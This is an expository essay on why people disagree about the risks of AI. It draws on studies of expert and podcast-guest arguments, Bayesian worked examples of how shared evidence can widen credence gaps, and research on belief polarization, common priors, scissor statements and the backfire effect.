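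Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, call this division a false binary. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether open models will be dangerous, whether AI companies hold undemocratic power, and how much say anyone has over where the technology goes. Many hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. There are more than two groups, including security professionals, regulators, libertarians, the open-source community and people who want to accelerate AI. Both the political left and the political right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who don't.

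The ethics camp also doesn't fit on a single line, because its members' views on the likelihood of catastrophe are a poor guide to their politics. They generally think uncontrollable AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, as the sceptics do, yet they want strong regulation. Bristow and colleagues observe that the two camps support many of the same policy proposals.

Still, a long list of disagreements doesn't prove that many of them are independent. The Uber consultation in Taiwan had 98 statements, yet participants divided mainly along one line. Bristow and colleagues accept that positions on their questions may correlate with the divide. They give examples of people who don't fit but don't count how many there are. They also concede that how likely people think AI is to get out of control is arguably a root difference between the camps, and that it influences later arguments about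 urgency, money, regulation and good faith.

The camps are real as social groups. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. But they sorted papers by keywords, and by that measure 51% of the authors with at least two papers had a mix of safety and ethics papers. Co-authorship is also only a rough guide to what researchers believe.

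### Where podcast guests part ways

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) tried to find where optimists and pessimists about AI begin to disagree. They took 463 transcripts of Lex Fridman's podcast, which features long interviews with scientists, executives and other public figures, and used language models to break the guests' arguments into premises. Two models worked independently and a third combined their results. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a moral judgement, and added unstated premises that the arguments needed.

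On existential risk, this produced 26 optimistic conclusions, 43 pessimistic ones and 13 neutral ones. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, and the models found a real disagreement in 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs. The models then searched each of those 1,072 for the earliest clash, the one that didn't depend on any other. The "expected" column below shows how often each type would have come first if that depended only on how common the type was in the arguments.

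| Type of premise | Came first | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 36.9% | 28.0% |
| Forecast | 26.7% | 15.1% |
| Factual | 18.8% | 38.1% |
| Definitional | 17.3% | 3.7% |
| Moral | 1.2% | 15.1% |

When Truong and colleagues grouped the causal disputes by theme, the same disagreement recurred. Optimists treated AI as something people design and can therefore control by designing it well, while pessimists treated its behaviour as emerging from a process that nobody fully understands. For instance, LeCun held that design can control how an AI behaves, whereas the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy held that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. The models labelled that dispute as factual rather than causal, although it clearly fits this theme, so the boundaries between the types are not sharp.

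The finding about morality is weaker than it looks. Guests left more than 90% of the moral premises unsaid, so the models had to supply them. For Yampolskiy, they added premises such as "Humanity being destroyed is bad", which LeCun is unlikely to dispute. A method that fills gaps with statements like this will rarely find a moral disagreement. Bristow and colleagues, by contrast, think the ethics and alignment camps do differ in their values, because one gives priority to people who are badly off now and the other to the greatest number, including future generations. Both findings could be right, because two people can agree that extinction would be terrible and still disagree about how much present harm to neglect to make it less likely.

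A sample of podcast guests can show which arguments influential people make in public and where those arguments first conflict, but not how common the arguments are. The host chose the guests, about 88% of them were men, and people with strong opinions about extinction are probably more likely to bring it up. The 1,072 disputes also come from only 69 conclusions, so one unusual guest can appear in dozens of disputes. The study compared arguments only with others on the same topic, so it couldn't test whether a guest's view of extinction predicted their view of open weights.

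### Three disagreements under one label

A "sceptic" may doubt that AI will become very capable, or may expect that it will but think it will be safe. Both kinds of sceptic took part in a public debate in 2023 on whether AI research poses an existential threat. The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued that it does, against LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. According to *Munk AI debate* (Byrnes, 2023), Tegmark and Bengio thought superhuman AI might arrive within 5 to 20 years, and LeCun gave roughly the same dates for human-level AI. Mitchell thought that dangerous AI was not coming in the foreseeable future.

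LeCun and Mitchell therefore had different cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. Fast progress would undermine Mitchell's case but barely affect LeCun's, since LeCun already expected it. LeCun's confidence rested on a design for obedient AI, which Byrnes thinks would produce AIs that callously pursue their own interests. Evidence that the design fails would matter far more to LeCun's position than to Mitchell's.

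Opinion on a policy also depends on what people expect the policy to do. Byrnes thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years, but was weakly against a proposed ban on large training runs. Byrnes compares this to thinking alcoholism is a big problem without wanting Prohibition back.

One writer on AI safety fits a single dividing line even less well. This writer puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and argued in 2025 that open-weight models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would kill perhaps 100,000 people a year on average, though the estimate was very uncertain. The writer still thought the benefits of releasing such models probably outweighed the harm, mainly because of the risk of takeover. The releases would help outside researchers study how to keep AI under control and would make the public more aware of what AI can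 do. However, the writer declined to campaign for them, and expected open weights to become harmful on balance once models could greatly speed up AI research itself.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe but opposes reserving the best systems for a "chosen few". In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, he places policies on a range from control to distribution. Restricting access may help against terrorists, but it could also let a small group take power, which he counts as another kind of catastrophe. He favours narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks, and thinks a verified pause should remain an option. He is a less clear exception to a single divide than the previous example, because he thinks things will more likely than not go well. He also works for OpenAI, which sells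 access to its models, though the essay gives his personal view.

### How far the single line holds

Beliefs about the danger of AI divide fairly well along one line. Field's survey and the podcast study used very different methods but found much the same division, between people who see AI as something we can control and people who don't. Where a person falls on that line is also some indication of how cautious they want governments to be.

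It is much less informative about particular policies, and it probably fails most often on open weights, since the same fear can lead people to support or oppose a release. The proper test would hide some of each person's answers and measure how well one number predicts them, as Andreou and Sirivianos did with Community Notes. It would need questions on capability, danger and a range of policies, and none of these surveys asked the same people about all three. Until one does, if a person puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%, there is good reason to ask what they think about a release, because that number is a poor basis for guessing.

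## How shared evidence can leave two people further apart

Showing the same evidence to two people who disagree about the danger of AI can widen the gap between their credences, even if both reason perfectly and agree about what the evidence means.

When Maria multiplied her odds by a likelihood ratio to judge whether a flatmate was at home, she was using the odds form of Bayes' rule. In symbols, it is:

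P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = P(C) / P(not C) × P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

C is the disputed claim, here that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and E is the new evidence. P(C | E) is the probability a person assigns to C after learning E.

### A gap that grows before it closes

Suppose Sam, a sceptic, has a credence of 0.12% in C, and Clara, who is concerned, has a credence of 20%. These figures come from a study in which sceptics and concerned experts examined the evidence together. Sam and Clara then learn of a result that they agree is ten times as likely if C is true as if it is false. Sam's odds rise from about 1:832 to about 1:83, or 1.2%, and Clara's rise from 1:4 to 10:4, or 71%. Both have multiplied their odds by ten, but the gap between their credences has grown from 20 percentage points to 70.

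Stronger evidence widens the gap further before it starts to close:

| Likelihood ratio | Sam | Clara | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 71% | 70 |
| 58 | 6.5% | 93.5% | 87 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 99.6% | 45 |
| 3,300 | 80% | 99.9% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 92% | 99.96% | 8 |

The gap peaks when the likelihood ratio equals 1 divided by the square root of the product of the two prior odds, about 58 here. At that point Clara is nearly sure of a catastrophe and Sam still thinks it unlikely. To bring the gap back to the 20 points they started with, they need evidence about 3,300 times likelier if C is true than if it is false. That amounts to three or four independent findings as strong as the first. Independent findings are hard to get, since two laboratories that find the same fault in similar models have mostly confirmed one finding.

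Sam and Clara haven't moved apart if their disagreement is measured in odds. Clara's odds were about 208 times Sam's at the start, and that ratio stays the same after any evidence the two interpret alike. The gap in percentage points grows because even a large change in odds makes little difference to a percentage near 0 or 100. Although the widening depends on the units, it matters in practice, because anyone deciding how much to give up to avoid a loss has to multiply the loss by its probability.

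Reassuring evidence brings Clara and Sam closer together. After a result that is ten times more likely if C is false than if it is true, Clara's probability for C drops to 2.4% and Sam's to 0.012%, leaving them only about 2.4 percentage points apart.

But neither of them can expect evidence to widen the gap on average. Suppose a test raises an alarm half the time if C is true and 5% of the time if C is false. An alarm would widen the gap to 70 points, and the absence of one would narrow it to about 12. Clara gives an alarm a 14% chance and Sam gives it 5%. Averaging over the two outcomes, Clara expects a gap of just under 20 points and Sam expects about 15.

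### What ten quiet releases show

Sam and Clara agreed about the likelihood ratio, but people who argue about AI often don't. Suppose companies have released ten powerful models and no disaster has followed. Clara believes that if C is true, each release had a 10% chance of causing a disaster that everyone would have noticed. The chance of ten releases without such a disaster is then 0.9^10, or about 35%. She believes that if C is false, there was no chance of such a disaster. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.35, and Clara's credence in C falls from 20% to about 8%.

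Omar also starts at 20%, but believes that the danger begins only above a level of capability that no released model has reached. Ten quiet releases were therefore certain, on Omar's view, whether or not C is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and Omar stays at 20%. Clara thinks Omar is ignoring a good safety record, while Omar thinks Clara is wrongly concluding from weaker models that much more capable ones will be safe.

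The ten quiet releases can't show which of them is right, because both views fit the releases equally well once the threshold is in doubt. But if a disaster at this stage would have raised Omar's credence in C, the lack of one must lower it at least slightly. Omar can stay at exactly 20% only by also treating an early disaster as no evidence for C.

Someone who gives the two views equal weight ends up in between, at about 14%. Each further quiet release reassures this person less, because it becomes likelier that any danger lies above the threshold. After ten releases, the threshold view accounts for about 74% of the weight they give to C. Further quiet releases below the threshold could never bring their credence in C under 11%.

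### Opposite conclusions from the same evidence

The same evidence sometimes moves people's views in opposite directions. In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Afterwards, supporters were more convinced that the death penalty deters crime, and opponents were more convinced that it doesn't. Many psychologists attribute such results to motivated reasoning, which means steering one's thinking towards a welcome conclusion.

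Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, argue that even perfect reasoners could move further apart after seeing the same evidence. In their simplest example, Smith and Jones leave an unfinished chess game in a lounge. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith has the white pieces and Bob thinks Jones does, so Alice concludes that Smith is the better player and Bob concludes that Jones is.

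If the hypothesis alone determines how likely the evidence is, and two people agree on those likelihoods, their beliefs must move in the same direction whatever their priors. They can move in opposite directions only if another factor also affects how likely the evidence is, as the colour of the pieces does, and the two people have different beliefs about that factor. Jern and colleagues also found that a set-up that lets two perfect reasoners move apart can, with other priors, make them move towards each other. Anyone who accepts that this convergence is rational therefore has to accept that the divergence can be rational too.

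They applied this to the death penalty experiment. Their Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, and 80% sure that most experts think it doesn't. Their Bob is 80% sure that it doesn't deter crime, and 80% sure that most experts think it does. Both agree that a study reaches the true answer 90% of the time if the experts are right, but that if the experts are wrong, their bias makes a study no better than a coin toss. The chance that the first study finds no deterrence and the second finds some is then 25% if the experts are wrong and only 9% if they are right, so the conflict between the studies is evidence that the experts are wrong. Because Alice thinks most experts probably reject deterrence, her credence in it rises from 80% to about 88%, while Bob's falls from 20% to about 12%.

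A 1991 experiment by Plous is closer to the disputes about AI. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a real breakdown that the plant had safely contained, and each side grew surer of its view. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may expect faults in any plant and judge it by whether it contains them, while opponents may think that a safe plant doesn't break down. News that an AI company had caught a dangerous fault just before a release could divide people in the same way. *Rational Irrationality* uses the same kind of model to study how beliefs about climate change polarise.

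Jern and colleagues don't claim that the people in these older experiments reasoned like this, since nobody recorded what they assumed. In their own experiment, they supplied the assumptions. They showed 417 people a chart of how common four diseases were, two in each of two classes, and asked which class a patient's disease belonged to. The participants then saw two test results that contradicted each other.

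In one condition, one test indicated the more common disease in the more likely class, and the second test indicated the rarer disease in the less likely class. A perfect reasoner would dismiss the second result as a probable error and become more confident in the original diagnosis. When the researchers pointed out that the tests couldn't both be accurate, 43% of people became more confident, compared with 22% in a control condition. Without that prompt, the most common response was to become less confident. People's assumptions therefore affected whether their confidence rose or fell, but many didn't respond as the theory requires.

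Perfect reasoners can diverge even when the probabilities aren't carefully chosen. When Jern and colleagues set the probabilities at random, the two reasoners moved apart in 4.8% to 11.7% of trials, depending on the set-up.

None of this can explain why people who sort themselves into like-minded groups so commonly go on to change their beliefs in predictable directions. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, points out that a standard Bayesian's present credence must equal the average of the credences that person might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Clara's numbers for the alarm test fit this rule, because a 14% chance of rising to 71% and an 86% chance of falling to about 12% average out at 20%. A student who joins an AI safety fellowship expecting to come out more worried breaks the rule, because someone who foresees good reasons for worry ought to be more worried already.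 Dorst thinks that predictable shifts like this can still be rational, but has to give up some standard assumptions to defend that view.

### One photograph, two colours

The MetaFilter commenter said that a real scissor statement would have to resemble the dress photograph that spread online in February 2015. Vision scientists have studied that photograph closely. Wallisch (2017), in *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation*, surveyed 13,417 people in two rounds a year apart. In the first round, 59% said they had seen the dress as white and gold, and 27% as black and blue, its actual colors.

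The leading explanation has the same structure as the chess example. People see the same pixels but make different assumptions about the lighting. The brain corrects for the colour of the light, which is why a white shirt still looks white at sunset. In this photograph, the clues about lighting are contradictory. Someone who assumes bluish light, such as daylight or shadow, discounts the blue and sees white and gold. Someone who assumes the yellowish light of an old-fashioned bulb discounts the yellow and sees black and blue.

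In both rounds, people who thought the dress was in shadow were more likely to see white and gold, by roughly 20% in the first and 40% in the second. This alone proves little, because people who saw a white dress might have decided afterwards that it must be in shadow. Wallisch therefore asked about sleep, since looking at the photograph could not have caused anyone's sleeping habits. Early risers get more daylight over their lives and late risers more artificial light, so early risers should be more likely to assume daylight and see white and gold. They were, but the effect was small. In the first round, strong early risers were 11% more likely than strong late risers to see white and gold, according to BuzzFeed News' *The Color You See "The Dress" Might Depend On When You Wake*. Wallisch recalled in a Slate article, *Two Years Later, We Finally Know Why People Saw "The Dress" Differently*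 (2017), that he had expected a subtle effect, partly because a job can make a late riser get up early.

An explanation made after the fact for a single photograph could still be wrong. In *Disagreeing about Crocs and socks*, Wallisch and Karlovich (2019) used their explanation to produce the same kind of disagreement on purpose. They photographed plastic clogs, which come in many colours, against a black background, and tuned coloured light so that pink clogs reflected something close to grey. Then they added white socks, which took on the colour of the light. A viewer who assumed that the socks were white could work out the colour of the light and see that the clogs were pink.

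In normal light, about 98% of the 5,762 participants agreed on the colour of the clogs, but in altered light they disagreed. In the most divisive picture, green was the most common answer at 40%, but pink, grey and beige each got more than 10%. People who saw the socks as white were over 12 times as likely to see the clogs as pink. People who wore white socks themselves were also more likely to see the socks in the picture as white, which suggests that experience shapes the assumption, though this effect was again small. Wallisch and Karlovich acknowledge that they still need to test clogs without informative socks.

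How people saw the clogs strongly predicted how they saw a disputed picture of a trainer, but hardly predicted how they saw the dress. So the study found no general tendency to see things one way, and the assumption that mattered for one picture was irrelevant to another.

These experiments may explain why a scissor statement seems obvious to each side. Witzel, Racey and O'Regan (2017) observe in *The most reasonable explanation of "the dress"* that people don't realise how much their judgement depends on an assumption about the light, so they are surprised when others see different colours. Wallisch and Karlovich think political disagreement works in a similar way, and advise people to discuss the assumptions behind a dispute instead of the disputed evidence. They didn't test that advice. It may be easier to follow in politics than it was with the dress, because people can list the assumptions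 behind a forecast but not the steps that led them to see a dress as gold. Another difference is that anyone could check the dress's colour by looking at the real one in daylight.

### When people who reason well must agree

Several theorems give conditions under which disagreement has to end. Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior, and their credences in a claim are common knowledge, then those credences are equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence. Common knowledge means that both people know both credences, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

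The proof starts with the set of possibilities that the two people's common knowledge leaves open. The first person would have the same credence in the claim whatever they had learnt within that set, so their average credence across the set is that same number. The same is true of the second person. Both averages equal the probability of the claim over the set, calculated from the same prior, so the two credences must be equal.

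Two people can know each other's credences and still disagree. Aumann shows this with an example that can be retold with cards. A dealer picks one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, at random, and Ann and Ben win if it is the 1 or the 4. The dealer tells Ann whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and tells Ben only whether it is the 4. Both know what kind of information the other gets.

The card is the 1. Ann knows it is low and puts the chance of winning at 1/2. Ben knows only that it isn't the 4 and puts the chance at 1/3. Each can work out the other's figure, but they still disagree. Ben then announces 1/3, which makes it common knowledge that the card isn't the 4. If the card were the 3, Ann would now know they had lost. When Ann sticks to 1/2, Ben can rule out the 3 and moves to 1/2 too. Repeating an unchanged opinion can therefore be informative, provided each person trusts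 the other's reasoning.

Sam and Clara know each other's probability estimates and still disagree. Either they began with different priors, or they lack common knowledge, perhaps because each suspects the other of reasoning badly. Aumann considered both explanations for real disputes. People who respect each other often disagree about probabilities, which might mean that their priors differ. But they may also suspect each other of systematic bias despite that respect.

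In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two people who watch the same endless stream of events but may start from different priors. If each gives some probability to anything the other thinks possible, each should be certain that their forecasts of the rest of the stream will eventually merge (QuantEcon, *Merging of Opinions*). Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes this as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data".

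QuantEcon illustrates merging with a simulated coin that lands heads 65% of the time. At first one observer puts the chance of heads at 11% and the other at 89%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are only about one percentage point apart.

Anyone who is completely certain fails to meet the theorem's condition. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero, so no evidence can change the mind of a sceptic whose credence is exactly 0%. The 0% attributed to Yann LeCun would be an example if he meant it literally. Enough evidence would change Sam's 0.12%, but the theorem doesn't specify how long that would take, and nobody can observe extinction repeatedly.

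The theorem also covers only forecasts of what people will observe, so it doesn't guarantee that they will agree about what explains their observations. Suppose Clara softens and gives the threshold view 10% of the weight, while Omar gives it 90%. After an endless run of quiet releases below the threshold, both expect the next such release to be quiet, as the theorem requires. But Clara's credence in C settles at about 2% and Omar's at about 18%.

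Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that this can happen even when people are almost sure how to interpret the evidence. They consider two people who watch the same endless series of signals to learn which of two states the world is in. In the standard model, each person knows how often a given signal appears in each state, so both learn the truth and agree. Acemoglu and colleagues add a little doubt about those frequencies. However small the doubt, some form of it leaves both people nearly certain that they will end up with substantially different beliefs.

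This is possible even though each person is also nearly certain of learning the truth, because agreement also requires each to be confident that the other will learn it. Even if both expect almost the same frequencies, they may disagree sharply about what a slight departure from them would mean. One person can then predict that the other will draw the wrong conclusion from the frequency they both expected.

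The result depends on the kind of doubt. In one example from Acemoglu and colleagues, agreement survives if the probability of errors about the signals falls very quickly as the errors get larger, as it does in a bell curve, but fails if it falls slowly. Beliefs can also stay close for a long time before they separate, so growing agreement may not last.

In one of their examples, a university president is considering a candidate for promotion, and a department chair has explained that a certain journal prints only exceptional work. If the candidate has three articles there, the president is impressed, and five would be more impressive. With 2,000, the president would start to doubt what the chair said about the journal. A safety test for AI could raise the same doubt. If three models pass, people may feel reassured, but if every model passes for years, some will conclude that the models are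 safe and others that the test can't detect the danger.

### "We just have different priors"

Sam and Clara could end the argument by saying they just have different priors. On this view, neither has made a mistake and there is nothing left to discuss.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that because priors come from sources such as genes, upbringing or training, a person can also have beliefs about how people got their priors. He calls these beliefs a pre-prior. He requires people to treat the way they got their priors as evidence, so that a person's prior matches what their pre-prior would imply once they learned which priors everybody had received. Under this requirement, people who agree closely enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors.

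Suppose a coin toss assigns twins to two university departments, one that leaves its students thinking a catastrophe from AI is likely and one that leaves them thinking it isn't. The toss had no connection with how dangerous AI is. If the twins accept that only the toss explains their difference, each needs grounds for believing that their own department is better at finding the truth in order to keep their prior. Without such a basis, as Hanson puts it, you appear to have no reason to think your own prior more accurate than other people's.

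Hanson's conclusion is controversial. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an essay on the argument, finds it interesting but not clearly right. One objection is that checking where a prior came from requires further assumptions, which have origins of their own. Nobody can trace these origins back forever, so people have to trust some starting point, and a flaw in its history may not be reason enough to drop it.

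Morris (1995) asks why economists let people have personal utilities, or measures of what they want, but not personal probabilities. Clara can like coffee more than Sam does without either being wrong, so perhaps the same is true when they disagree about how likely AI is to cause harm. Hanson, in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, replies that calling an event unlikely is different from saying its consequences matter little to you, so the freedom to choose one's own utilities doesn't automatically extend to probabilities.

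Asking where a prior came from is useful even if Hanson's formal argument fails. Sam might answer that predictions of doom have a long record of failure, and Clara that AI systems have repeatedly exceeded forecasts of what they could do. Both answers describe evidence that they can show each other, not priors in the strict sense. So it is often premature to say "We just have different priors", because what people call a prior comes mostly from things they have read and seen.

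Some disagreements may be too deep for argument to resolve. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), the philosopher Robert Fogelin argued that an argument works only if the two sides share enough beliefs and ways of settling questions. When they disagree about these basics, neither can offer a reason that the other accepts as a reason, even if both are intelligent, consistent and unbiased. Fogelin's examples included abortion, where people may agree on the biological facts and still disagree about the moral status of a fetus.

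The dispute about AI looks mostly shallower than that. In the podcast arguments that Truong and colleagues analysed, optimists and pessimists usually disagreed about causes and forecasts, which evidence can in principle settle. The dispute might become deep if the two sides disagreed about what counts as evidence. If Sam trusts only track records and Clara also trusts theoretical arguments about machines that don't exist yet, more evidence of either kind won't persuade both of them.

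Richard Feldman replied to Fogelin in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* (2005) that people can resolve even a deep disagreement rationally without either side persuading the other. If neither side can show that its framework is better, both can suspend judgement. That option is open to someone who simply believes or disbelieves a claim.

It is less clear what compromise would mean for Sam and Clara, who already hold their views as probabilities. They might choose a midpoint, but the ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of about 1.7%. They would first have to agree on which average to use.

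## How argument turns a disagreement into two camps

Bayes' rule can explain why Sam's and Clara's views stay far apart, but not why they might come to despise each other. Several writers have tried to explain how people who merely disagree become hostile camps, and most look at what happens when people argue.

### Two blind spots and one word

Anna Salamon posted *Scissors Statements for President?* on LessWrong in November 2024, around the day of the American presidential election, to explain why the candidates set people so fiercely against each other. The post offers a toy model, which Salamon warns may be wrong. In the model, people who understand one of two concerns, A and B, tend not to understand the other. Candidate X would be a disaster for A, so X looks acceptable only to people who don't understand A, and candidate Y likewise looks acceptable only to people who don't understand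 B.

Salamon was writing about voters, but the same steps could occur in a dispute over an AI release. In a hypothetical case, a company has built a model that is very good at biology. A is misuse, such as a terrorist using the model to make a pathogen. B is concentrated control, the danger that whoever holds the strongest models gains power over everyone else. X is an open-weight release and Y is a restricted one.

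1. Susan knows a lot about disease outbreaks and sees at once what could go wrong with open weights. She has hardly thought about concentrated control, so a restricted release looks fine to her.
2. Robert has thought for years about what governments and companies do with unchecked power, but knows little about pathogens. Open weights look fine to him.
3. Susan asks the keenest supporters of open weights how they would stop a terrorist from using the model. They have no good answer, and she correctly concludes that they don't understand misuse.
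4. She then assumes that this is why they want open weights. In fact they want them because of concentrated control. She decides that they have nothing to teach her.
5. Robert questions the keenest supporters of restricted release, correctly finds that they don't understand concentrated control, and makes the same mistake.
6. Among Susan's friends, a word such as "safety" comes to mean both that misuse matters and that concentrated control is a fake worry. Whenever she confirms a fact about misuse, she feels surer of both. Robert's friends come to use "openness" in the opposite way.

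After that, both find it harder to learn. If Susan starts to worry about concentrated control, her friends will think she has stopped caring about misuse.

In the model, Susan follows the usual advice to ask her opponents questions and listen to the answers, and it makes things worse. Her mistake comes in the fourth step. If people don't understand misuse, she has reason to discount what they say about misuse, but not what they say about monopolies. She also asked the staunchest supporters, who were most likely to have a blind spot. The AI safety writer who expected open-weight models to cause many deaths, but still leaned towards releasing them, would have understood her question and given her a reason she hadn't considered.

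That writer also doesn't fit the model, in which only people who don't see the danger of misuse should find open weights acceptable. Neither does Boaz Barak, who worries both about terrorists and about a small group taking power. Some people see both dangers and weigh them differently. But if Salamon is right about the rest, people who understand both dangers should at least think better of their opponents. A survey could test that by quizzing people on each danger and asking what they think of the other side.

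### Loyalty, outrage and ballots

Susan's blind spot is unintentional, but the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman argues in *Discursive Warfare and Faction Formation* that factions are wrong on purpose, because a distorted belief can show which group someone belongs to in a way that a belief any sensible person would reach can't. Hoffman compares these distorted beliefs to the phantom towns that mapmakers sometimes add to catch plagiarists, since a rival who had surveyed the ground would leave them out. Hoffman also alludes to a Chinese story in which an official tests people's loyalty by calling a deer a horse to see who will agree, which he couldn't have done by calling it a deer.

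Hoffman also thinks people benefit from fighting. They can keep a dispute going by picking out the opponents with the most exaggerated blind spots, and attract spectators by overstating how much they disagree. This mostly harms bystanders who mistake the performance for a sincere quarrel. Econlib's *Truth Loyalty Signaling and Externalities* similarly suggests that people repeat political claims they know to be false partly because overstatement shows loyalty.

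If Hoffman is right, the errors should shrink in private. Supporters of open weights, for example, should admit more about misuse in an anonymous survey than on a public forum. Salamon's model predicts no such difference, because in it people can't see the other danger. Hoffman gives examples but no measurements. One example is LessWrong, whose community Hoffman accuses of clinging to exaggerated versions of the blind spots of its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. A comment under the essay points out that false beliefs can also benefit the people who hold them by influencing what others do. An overconfident startup founder attracts investors, and a charity that exaggerates the urgency of a problem attracts donations. Each side in the AI dispute could easily accuse the other of benefiting from false beliefs in this way.

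Scott Alexander offered another explanation in *The Toxoplasma Of Rage* (2014), four years before he wrote the scissor story. The essay, which the New Statesman reprinted as *PETA, Ferguson, jihad, Doctor Who, rape, and kitten pics* (2015), is about which cases people hear of. The animal rights group PETA once offered to pay the water bills of poor families in Detroit if they gave up meat. Many people hated the offer, and it was widely discussed. Vegan Outreach, which Alexander considers far more responsible, gets almost no attention. Controversial cases spread because people argue about them, even when those cases damage the cause.

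Alexander's main example comes from American policing in 2014. Among white people with an opinion, 63% sided with Eric Garner, whom police had choked in New York, but 73% sided with the officer who shot Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. Garner's case came first, yet Americans fought over Brown's for months and only then took up Garner's. Over that period, white people's confidence that their local police treated the races equally rose from 35% to 52%. Alexander reads this as a backlash, though he says the wording of the question might explain the rise. About 80% to 90% of people supported the protesters' concrete demand, cameras on police officers, both before and after the dispute.

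"The Toxoplasma of Rage" by Scott Alexander is named after a parasite that reproduces in cats and makes infected rats easier for cats to catch. Alexander thinks outrage spreads in a similar cycle, in which each side's anger provokes the other's and no one has to plan it. Posts about charity on his blog got about 2,000 views, while the most divisive posts got about 16,000.

If Alexander's account is right, people should argue most about the AI releases with the most ambiguous evidence, even if other releases are more dangerous. Salamon's and Hoffman's accounts don't predict this. Alexander's would also explain how people can fight bitterly over a case while agreeing about policy, much as American voters of both parties put safety before innovation but disagree about Trump's record on AI. However, Alexander chose the examples to fit his account, and a single blog's traffic is weak evidence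 about the news in general.

Some commenters on Salamon's post blamed the voting system. They argued that divisiveness is a winning strategy when the candidate with the most votes simply wins. If so, countries that let voters rank the candidates should have less divisive ones. This argument helps explain where divisive candidates come from, which Salamon's model leaves open. But it can't explain a split over an AI model, since nobody holds an election to decide whether to release one.

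Another commenter blamed motivated reasoning, saying that people quickly turn their attention away from ideas that feel bad. If so, people should become more entrenched when they see evidence they dislike, even without the opponent that Salamon's model requires. Psychologists have been testing that prediction for decades.

### Alone with the evidence

The death penalty experiment in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) is the classic evidence for motivated reasoning. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found the study that agreed with them more convincing. They tended to accept welcome findings at face value and look for faults in unwelcome ones, and they reported moving further toward the views they already held.

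Later work made this polarisation look less common. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four follow-up studies and again found that people favoured essays they agreed with. People also reported that their attitudes to the death penalty had polarised, and the effect was generally stronger among those with extreme views. But people who say that an essay made them surer may be mistaken. In 1996, *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* distinguished people who moved from a moderate position to an extreme one from people who started out neutral and formed a moderate opinion. Only the first group had really polarised, and such cases were infrequent. The paper also suggests that simply thinking about the topic produces the change, so the evidence itself may not be the cause.

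In 2010, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who were told nobody had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq became more convinced that somebody had. Researchers call this a backfire effect. Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for it among thousands of people and across many issues. According to a summary by Flynn and Li, also titled *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, none of the experiments showed it, perhaps because most people avoid the effort of arguing against a correction.

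Wood and Porter told the journalism institute Poynter (2016) that people across the political spectrum generally moved at least part of the way towards the facts when corrected. People were especially happy to accept a correction that let them contradict the other side. So motivated reasoning seems to affect how far people move more than the direction they move in.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, similarly found no backlash in three large survey experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, even under conditions where theory predicted it was likely. In all three, people's views moved in the direction of the information, a result that still holds after the *Errata* corrected eight details of the article. *Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire* (2026), a meta-analysis pooling the results of many studies, also found that corrections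 are not generally counterproductive, though how well they work depends on the topic, the setting and the person.

Two camps can both move in the right direction without getting any closer together. The title of Coppock (2016), *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, describes how people responded to political information in 20 survey experiments. "Homogeneous" means that different kinds of people changed their views by similar amounts. If sceptics and the concerned both become slightly more worried after reading a report, neither side has resisted persuasion, but the gap between them is as wide as before.

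Accepting a fact may not change what someone wants done about it. The blog post *Monty Python Argument Clinic Sketch* (2018) quotes Wood as saying that people who had received a correction had the same policy preferences as people who hadn't. In disputes over AI, this is probably a bigger obstacle than corrections backfiring. Someone might accept new evidence about how much a model helps with bioweapons and still want its weights released.

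### The rigidity study

Perhaps people with strong political views are a stubborn minority whose refusal to change their minds doesn't show up in averages. Psychologists have long disagreed about who is most rigid. Some think it is conservatives, some think it is people at both extremes, and others think all political groups are about equally rigid. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) ran an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents design together. Researchers from all three camps agreed on a test they considered fair, and a moderator from outside the camps analysed the data.

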